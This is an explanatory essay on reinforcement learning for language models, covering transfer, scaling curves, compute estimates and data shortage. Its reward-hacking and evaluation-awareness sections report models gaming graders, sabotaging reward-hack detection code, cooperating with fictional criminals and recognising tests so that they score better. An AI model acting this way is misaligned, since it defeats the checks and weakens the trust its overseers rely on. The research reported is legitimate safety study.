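### Mixing languages

R1-Zero's habit of mixing English and Chinese in one chain of thought is less impressive, but the evidence for it is better. *DeepSeek-R1* traces the habit to the base model's multilingual training data. R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the language of its reasoning.

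DeepSeek studied the habit in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from worked examples like R1's. It trained one version with the usual rewards and another with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The version with the usual rewards kept to one language less and less as training continued, while the extra reward kept consistency stable. The experiment doesn't quite meet the third condition because it started from a fine-tuned model rather than a base model, but it does measure a change during training, which Ring-Zero's examples do not.

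It isn't clear why the habit of switching languages grows. A model might switch because a term is shorter or more precise in another language, or simply because nothing requires it to use only one. If switching were important to its reasoning, preventing it should reduce performance. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in coding.

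Even the small loss in coding may have another cause. DeepSeek added the language reward to the reward for correct answers. When every answer in a group is right, only the language reward differs between them, and GRPO magnifies those small differences just as it magnifies a small bonus for length. The model then spends part of its training learning to keep to one language. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find reasoning in a single language easier to read.

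### Transfer to other fields

An ability can also be unexpected because it appears in a field the training didn't cover. R1-Zero is of little use for studying this. It was trained on mathematics, science, logic and programming, so its high score on science questions isn't evidence of transfer. It wasn't trained to follow general instructions, and it got worse at following them.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) took models whose developers had improved their mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Some models had improved outside mathematics and others had got worse. Across model families and sizes, the training method was the factor that consistently predicted whether a model had improved. Models trained by reinforcement learning did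 much better on other tasks than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which had often lost earlier abilities.

Because finished models differ in many ways besides the training method, the researchers also trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics alone with each method. Skills learned through reinforcement learning again carried over better to other subjects.

A likely reason is that a model trained with rewards learns from its own answers, which it was already inclined to produce, while imitation pushes it towards text that someone else wrote. The 2026 comparison of internal features described earlier fits this explanation, since fine-tuning created many features specific to the new model, while reinforcement learning mostly adjusted shared ones. Reinforcement learning may therefore appear to transfer better partly because it preserves existing skills. A model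 that keeps its coding skill will look better than one that has lost it, even if neither learned anything about coding from mathematics.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with their own earlier versions, which is closer to what the test requires. Reinforcement learning on math generally improved results on math problems outside the training data, from school word problems to AIME, but the improvement did not readily extend to code, science or logic. On a logic puzzle, the largest models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, got worse as training continued. The paper suggests that intensive math training may interfere with the abilities needed for such puzzles.

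These findings are compatible because reinforcement learning can preserve other abilities better than imitation does while adding little to them. The evidence is reasonably good for transfer within mathematics but mixed for transfer from mathematics to other fields.

Both studies date from 2025, and larger models with more varied training may transfer more. But this is becoming harder to test in commercial models, because developers now train them on many kinds of task. Anthropic has thousands of task environments for reinforcement learning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). When such a model improves in a new field, outsiders can't easily tell whether the skill transferred from other tasks or came from training in that field.

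### New mathematics

A correct proof of an open problem would be better evidence of an ability that goes beyond human text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, claims such results in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. OpenAI had been evaluating its models on open problems for more than a year. He writes that after an upgrade, the new model "started producing groundbreaking results", including answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about.

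In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Anyone can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI or its model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass.

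Mathematicians have to check each manuscript that has no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that these results could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how much new mathematics the model has produced. A formal check also can't show whether a result is important or was already published in another form.

A model that proves a new theorem has gone beyond the results in human text, but not necessarily beyond the methods found there. It may have assembled the proof entirely from published techniques, as mathematicians often do. In the artificial algebra experiments, models solved long problems by becoming reliable at familiar steps, and a model could produce a proof in the same way.

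These results also don't show what reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the models, so outsiders can't tell what the rewards were or whether fine-tuning included worked proofs. With an automatic proof checker, a developer can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes, so a model could produce a breakthrough even if it very rarely succeeds. To find out whether training created the ability, someone would have to give the base model the same number of attempts.

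### What OpenAI foresaw

Pachocki himself gives most of the credit to pretraining. He wants developers to track progress with a model's log-perplexity, also called its pretraining loss. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *t*, the loss over *n* tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t$$

A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%. OpenAI's published figures come mainly from tests on its internal code.

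Pachocki associates particular abilities with particular losses. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively. Exceptional abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and the run of new mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76. He says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses. He expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

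OpenAI could therefore foresee that its models would get better at prediction, but not what they would be able to do as a result. Reasoning is a partial exception. According to Pachocki, OpenAI saw the beginnings of reasoning in GPT-4's chains of thought, which motivated it to strengthen the ability deliberately with reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1-preview. They came from a project called RLSlow, and he describes the method as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought.

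This endorsement of elicitation is notable because OpenAI has trained many of the leading reasoning models and can compare them with their base versions, but the article presents no such comparison. It also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its pretraining loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, based his reply on that weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage he describes as teaching models to solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

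| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below both reasoning models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have practically the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes from OpenAI's own curve that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what followed pretraining.

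The curve may be less precise than it looks. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape results from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Even if the figures are exact, they can't be used to tell whether reinforcement learning elicited abilities the model already had or discovered new ones. Benchmarks mostly measure how reliably a model performs, so its score can rise a lot when training makes rare successes common. Kaplan's comparison shows that pretraining loss is a poor predictor of what a finished model will do. Pachocki could accept this and still be right that the underlying abilities came from pretraining.

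### Reward hacking

Training sometimes rewards the habits that developers least want. A grader that checks programs by running tests can accept one that doesn't work, for instance if the program ends the process early with a signal that means success. Once a model finds such a trick by chance, reinforcement learning strengthens it like any other successful answer.

DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it used a reward model to judge how helpful R1's answers were. The reward kept rising during training while R1's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This surprised nobody who knew the method. It also doesn't meet the first condition of the test, because the flawed reward reinforced what R1 was doing. It would be more surprising if learning to cheat on one task changed how a model behaves on others.

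In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model developed bad behavior they hadn't trained it for. They continued the model's pretraining on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards in real Anthropic programming environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they had intended. At the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing those tasks.

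In one test, the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the work. It also cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

The sabotage is a clearer example of something nobody trained for than most of the abilities described above. Training didn't reward it, the added documents described cheating rather than sabotage, and it increased as training went on. The cheating wasn't spontaneous, since the researchers had supplied both the knowledge and the opportunity.

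In a second experiment, the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The researchers think the model had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and that permission weakened the association. If so, the misbehaviour elsewhere also depended on human text, even though nobody demonstrated or rewarded it.

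Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments have since contributed to some incidents outside such experiments, according to 凤凰网's report on Kaplan's article. Kaplan also worries that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model's behaviour depart from what people intend. A developer with thousands of environments can't expect every grader to be sound, and a trick that works in only a few environments can still earn rewards many times during a long run.

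### Evaluation awareness

A model can also learn to recognise when someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, reported that this became more common during one reinforcement learning run. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 2% of its chains of thought at the start of the run and in 20.6% by the end.

Nobody is known to have rewarded such remarks, but working out what a grader wants can help a model earn a reward, so training may have encouraged the habit indirectly. The starting point was also an early stage of the run, which is close to but not the same as the base model that the test for unexpected behaviour requires.

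Longer reasoning could account for part of the increase, as it could for R1-Zero's reflective words. If a model mentions tests at a constant rate per token, its chains of thought would have to become about 11 times longer for the share that mention one to rise from 2% to 20.6%. That is a large increase, but possible over a long training run. The share in which the model recognises a test may be higher than 20.6%, because a model can recognise one without writing that it has.

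A model that recognises a test can look better than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the average score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent Claude models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Larger models may really behave better, but Kaplan cautions that they may also be better at noticing the tests.

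Pachocki expects models to keep becoming more aware of evaluation and training as pretraining improves. This may be compatible with the increase that Apollo and OpenAI measured during reinforcement learning. A model that predicts text well has probably read many descriptions of AI tests and can recognise one, and reinforcement learning could then teach it to use that knowledge. To separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, researchers would need to give the same tests to a series of base models and their reward-trained versions.

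Tests can also miss a habit because they are too short. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on difficult, open-ended problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests.

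## How far more compute for reinforcement learning carries

DeepSeek expects that, with enough computing power, models trained with rewards will surpass people at any task a program can grade. The amount needed depends on how fast accuracy rises with compute and whether it levels off before it passes human accuracy.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict both. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), mostly on training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training set and had the model attempt each of these 16 times after every 100 steps. The average share of right answers followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

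$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and *R*₀ is the share the model gets right at the start. *A* is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve climbs. *B* and *C*mid describe how efficiently a training recipe uses compute.

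An invented example shows why the ceiling and the speed need separate numbers. Both recipes start at 20% and have *B* = 1.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 50%, midpoint at 1,000 hours | Ceiling 60%, midpoint at 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| 4,000 | 44.0% | 42.9% |
| 8,000 | 46.7% | 49.1% |
| 16,000 | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 49.7% | 58.8% |

A researcher who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the recipe that does worse with more compute. Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern among real methods, some of which looked better on a small compute budget but fell behind on a large one.

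Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%. If the curve holds, extra compute alone would not take that model past 61% on problems like those it was trained on. The developer would also have to change the model, the training problems or the recipe.

The curve predicted long runs well. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. The longest run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's training, but on newer chips and with a much smaller model.

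But these predictions only cover a doubling or tripling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the kind of formula that Shen and colleagues used in chess. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, and their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. The middle of a sigmoid looks nearly straight, so a run has to approach the ceiling before anyone can tell reliably where it is, or whether there is one. Shen and colleagues chose the straight line for this reason.

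### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time and compared the fitted curves.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Capping each token's weight instead of clipping | Much higher | Somewhat faster |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 52% to 61% | No faster |
| Larger model | Much higher | Much faster |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
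| More questions per update | Higher | Slower at first |
| Generating new answers while training continues | Almost the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Almost the same | Little change |
| 8 to 32 answers per question, with the same total | Same | Same |

The larger model overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, which fits Ring-Zero's gains from model size.

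More precise arithmetic raised the model's ceiling by 9 points without teaching it any mathematics. It reduces the mismatch in probabilities that made Ring-Zero's training collapse when left uncorrected. A measured ceiling may therefore reflect a fault in the training rather than a limit on what the base model knows.

The division between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect only speed is also less firm than it appears in the table. When the team undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed, even those without the precise arithmetic or the cap on token weights. Each of these two choices apparently corrects a problem that the rest of the recipe can also make up for. The team's summary lists the choice of training problems as affecting only speed, but in an early test, dropping problems that the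 model had mastered raised the ceiling.

### Ord's estimate

Khatri's experiments used models that were small by commercial standards. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much leading models improve with more reinforcement learning, and concluded that improving them this way takes an extremely large amount of compute.

Ord started with OpenAI's two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME. A later version, which he reproduces in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, confirms that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute for thinking, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much for reinforcement learning. The second line is about half as steep, so the same gain needs four tenfold increases instead of two. Ord concludes that moving from 20% to 80% takes 10,000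 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

His rounded readings actually give about 4,300. A similar chart for o3, where 10,000 times as much training raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%, gives about 7,400. The estimate is rough but has the right order of magnitude for these charts.

Ord then extends the comparison to a whole generation of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier studies estimate that matching the improvement from one such step by having a model think longer takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer.

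| Gain | Increase in thinking | Increase in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 | 3 times | 10 times |
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The last figure is by far the least certain, because it is the square of an uncertain number. If 300 times as much thinking were enough for a generation, rather than 1,000 times, the figure for reinforcement learning would fall from 1,000,000 to 90,000.

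Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they had been spending almost nothing on it. If reinforcement learning first adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much adds 10%, and the total rises by less than a tenth. But once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten. Ord thinks xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. He calculates that to multiply Grok 4's training compute by a million, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the one it had.

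In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. In his later version, he allows for "another jump or two" from using 10 or 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

### Better recipes and cheaper answers

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord draws strong conclusions from a few points on charts with missing numbers. It also argues that the slope isn't fixed. In Khatri's experiments, ScaleRL improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's methods improved that much after o3, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100, because doubling the slope would cut the tenfold increases needed from four to two. This is plausible, since OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the cost. But Khatri's runs were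 much smaller than OpenAI's, and nobody outside the company knows its current slope.

Epoch AI also responds to Ord's argument that reinforcement learning mostly helps by letting models think longer, so users have to pay for the gain with every answer. It accepts much of this but finds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. After adjusting for price per token, GPT-5.2 cost about a third as much.

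This makes Ord's conclusion about costs less worrying but doesn't change his main estimate. Cheaper answers help people use an ability that some model already has, but they don't reduce the training needed to reach the next ability.

Ord's exchange rate between thinking and training also does not apply to tasks that the older model fails however long it thinks. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning makes some of these tasks possible.

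### What laboratories have disclosed

Ord's forecast depends on how much of their compute developers already use for reinforcement learning, and they have disclosed little about this. DeepSeek has disclosed the most. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. In its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek reported that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, cost more than 10% as much as pretraining.

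OpenAI has said that o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, but not what share of the total this was. When xAI presented Grok 4, it showed a chart comparing compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Ord reads the two amounts as roughly equal. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, the coding company Cursor used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. If so, post-training can take more than half of the total compute, though that share would be easy to reach with a small base model.

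These shares also depend on whether compute is measured in chip time or calculations. A chip does fewer calculations per hour when it generates text than when it pretrains a model, because it spends more time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning involves half as many calculations as an hour of pretraining. R1-Zero's 3.75% of GPU-hours would then be about 1.9% of calculations. If the equal bars for Grok 4 show chip time, its pretraining would have used twice as many calculations as its reinforcement learning.

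Scale AI, which supplies training data and tasks to developers, says that more than half of its training work involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). The increase shows growing demand for reinforcement learning, but not how developers divide their compute.

### One bit per answer

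Part of the reason why reinforcement learning might need so much compute is that a pass or fail carries so little information. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, learning the result of one attempt provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 1% it is only 0.08 bits, because the model almost always fails and another failure is no surprise. The answer may be 100 tokens long or 100,000, but the limit is the same.

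An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website compares this with showing the model the right answer, which provides −log₂ *p* bits. For simplicity, the essay assumes the answer is a single token.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
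| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Reward is the better source of information only when the model succeeds more than 50% of the time. According to the essay, this limit is worse than it looks, because raising a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much compute as raising it from 1% to 10%. A model that starts from nothing would therefore spend most of its training at success rates so low that a grade teaches it almost nothing.

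Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also accounts for the length of the answer. He estimates that a model gains up to about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. The first version of R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so a grade gave it less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens per attempt at software tasks that take a person over an hour. It would then gain about a millionth as much information per token as in pretraining.

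Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, objects, like Kambhampati, that training reinforces every step of a successful answer, including the wrong turns. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he compares learning from a final grade to "sucking supervision through a straw". He says a person who finds a solution would review it and decide which parts had gone well.

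Karpathy doesn't think grading each step would be enough to solve the problem. He describes a run in which a language model graded the answers and the rewards suddenly became perfect. The answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the grader scored them as fully correct. He still considers reinforcement learning better than imitation alone, because it can find solutions people might never come up with. He expects further progress to need several new ideas of similar importance.

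### Why a few bits can be enough

Despite these arguments, reward training often improves a model within a few hundred steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains this by the relevance of the information to the task. Pretraining provides far more information, but most of it concerns things like the exact wording of a web page, and the updates that would help with the task can get lost among the others. A grade provides at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the model succeeded at the task.

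The essay points out that fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning gives the model something to predict at every token. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model wrote those solutions and so learns little from their wording. It mainly learns which attempts were correct, which is the same information a reward provides.

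The more convincing argument is that a large improvement may not require many bits. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. To make it succeed almost every time, training has to pick out the answers that make up 0.1% of the model's probability, which takes about 10 bits. A thousand attempts at that success rate provide up to 11 bits. Learning a language takes far more. By Ord's figures, a model like GPT-4 could have gained up to 30 trillion bits from pretraining. Gaining that many at one bit per answer would take almost six million times as many answers as R1-Zero wrote.

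According to the essay, reinforcement learning therefore works only where the base model is already a few bits away from success, which is why developers now train models on examples of the desired behaviour before using rewards. This is close to the elicitation view, although practice on easier problems may keep bringing harder ones within reach.

Ord acknowledges that some bits matter more than others and that his figures are upper limits. He guesses that the shortage of information limits the range of tasks a model improves at more than how much it improves at them. A model could then become excellent at the tasks it practises while gaining little elsewhere, which fits the mixed evidence on transfer from mathematics to other fields.

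### Forecasts and the models of 2026

AI progress had not slowed overall by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 had scored about 150 a year earlier. That rise is about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and o1 on Anthropic's version of the index. OpenAI's models have since begun to produce new mathematics.

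This is evidence against the view that progress would stall after GPT-5, but it hardly tests Ord's estimate. His forecast was about reinforcement learning compute, and he allowed for another jump or two. Pachocki links OpenAI's new mathematical results to a lower pretraining loss, so some of the year's progress probably came from pretraining, which Ord thought had stopped scaling.

Researchers disagree about what drove the rest. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute major gains to more compute for reinforcement learning. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suspects that developers have mostly widened and improved the training data, without making models learn much more from each example. Public benchmarks can't settle this, because a new model usually differs from the last in its base model, training tasks, algorithm and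 thinking time all at once.

Grok 4 shows that compute alone can be a poor guide to a model's ability. It had one of the largest known amounts of reinforcement learning and, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, more pretraining data than any earlier model. Yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect it lacked improvements that other developers had made to their methods.

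The choice of training tasks can also change which model leads. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Training compute alone can't explain both results. Scale AI's head of product for training environments says developers increasingly concentrate on different kinds of work, so part of a benchmark gain may come from practising similar tasks.

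To isolate the effect of training compute, a developer would have to publish results from one long run with the same base model, tasks and algorithm, and test every checkpoint with the same limit on thinking. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 are the closest to this for commercial models. But reasoning models tend to write longer answers as training continues, so even those curves probably combine the effects of more training and more thinking.

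## Whether reinforcement learning relieves the shortage of training text

Each generation of language models has trained on more text, and the amount developers use is growing much faster than the amount people write. Reinforcement learning could ease the resulting shortage, because the model writes its own solutions and a program checks them. How much it helps depends on how much unused text remains and on what this kind of training requires in place of text.

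### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that the public web contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It takes Google's index to contain about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These inputs alone give roughly 440 trillion tokens, somewhat less than the paper's estimate.

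| Source | Estimated stock (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages | 130 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 |
| Images, converted to an equivalent in text | 300 |
| Video, converted to an equivalent in text | 1,350 |

Much of this text is too poor to be useful. The team judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, though it gains less each time. The team treated this reuse as multiplying the stock by three to five.

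Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in a summary of the revised paper that the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens after both adjustments. That figure counts repeats, so there is less distinct text, probably around 100 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek pretrained R1-Zero's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the effective stock. The largest training sets have historically grown by a factor of 2.4 per year, and at that rate a twentyfold increase takes about three and a half years. Starting from the base model's release in December 2024, training sets would reach the size of the full stock in 2028. That is also the team's median forecast, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The stock would run out sooner if developers trained small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. If they used a hundred times the usual ratio of text to parameters, they would have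 used up the stock by 2025.

The team has already pushed back its forecast once. In 2022, it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text does little harm. Each finding increased the estimated stock of text several times over, so another such finding could push the date back again.

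Private text could also delay the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), enough to delay it by about a year and a half. But using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies control the text. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* also disputes that data has run out, but OpenMined develops tools for using private data, so it has an interest in the answer. Paying people to write more isn't practical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would take a year to produce 70 trillion words, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

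### Pretraining since the forecast

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, drew wide attention to the shortage in December 2024. He told a conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power grows while "we have but one internet". Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, reports that he also suggested other ways to make progress, including using data that models generate themselves.

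A year later, Sutskever was less confident that reinforcement learning would take over. The Decoder reports that he called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an age of research. Developers were still scaling up reinforcement learning, but he thought more resources no longer guaranteed a leap in quality.

The few training sets whose size developers have published kept growing after the forecast. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024, and Alibaba used 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many, for Qwen3 a year later. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and earlier Qwen models had written some of Qwen3's text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish such figures for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has nearly used all the text it can get.

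Pretraining has not ended. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that developers were still improving it, although their focus was on adding compute for reinforcement learning. The pretraining losses that Pachocki published later that year also continued to fall. A lower loss can come from a larger model, better methods or more text, so it doesn't show that the supply of text is still growing.

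Developers also rewrite text they already have. For Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this on a set of factual passages. A model trained on the original wording ten times scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites scored 28.9%. Rewriting adds no facts, but it apparently helps a model learn more from the facts it is given.

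Models can easily write large amounts of text from scratch. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were writing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model that trains on its own output over several generations can lose the variety of human writing and become repetitive. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Villalobos and colleagues consider machine-written text most promising where a program can check it, as in mathematics and programming. The check adds information that the model's text didn't contain, namely which answers are right, and reinforcement learning relies on the same information.

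### What R1-Zero needed instead

R1-Zero's run shows how far reinforcement learning reduces the need for new human text. The table combines figures from *DeepSeek-R1* with some arithmetic.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Text for pretraining the base model | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Questions presented (10,400 steps of 32) | 332,800 |
| Different questions, if the run made 1.6 passes | 208,000 |
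| Text in those questions, at 207 tokens each | 43 million tokens |
| Answers the model wrote (16 per question) | 5.3 million |
| Most text those answers could contain | 211 billion tokens |

The number of different questions is uncertain, since DeepSeek's published list contains fewer than half as many. The average of 207 tokens covers only mathematics, science and logic questions, because DeepSeek doesn't give a length for programming questions, which are probably longer.

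Neither uncertainty changes the result much. By these figures, the questions contained one token for every 340,000 tokens of pretraining text. People also had to supply the answers, but in mathematics an answer is often just a number.

The model wrote nearly everything else it learned from. It wrote at most 211 billion tokens, and the true total is lower because that figure assumes every answer reached the length limit. Even the maximum equals only 1.4% of the pretraining text, and at the reported rate OpenAI's models would have written more than that in two days. Reinforcement learning therefore needs little human text, but R1-Zero needed that text in addition to the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pretraining.

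### Questions run out too

A model can train on a good web page more than once, but a question becomes less useful as the model gets better at answering it. When training compares 16 answers to the same question, the model learns nothing if all 16 are correct. This happens in 44% of groups when the model answers correctly 95% of the time, and in 85% when it answers correctly 99% of the time. To continue training, a developer then needs harder questions.

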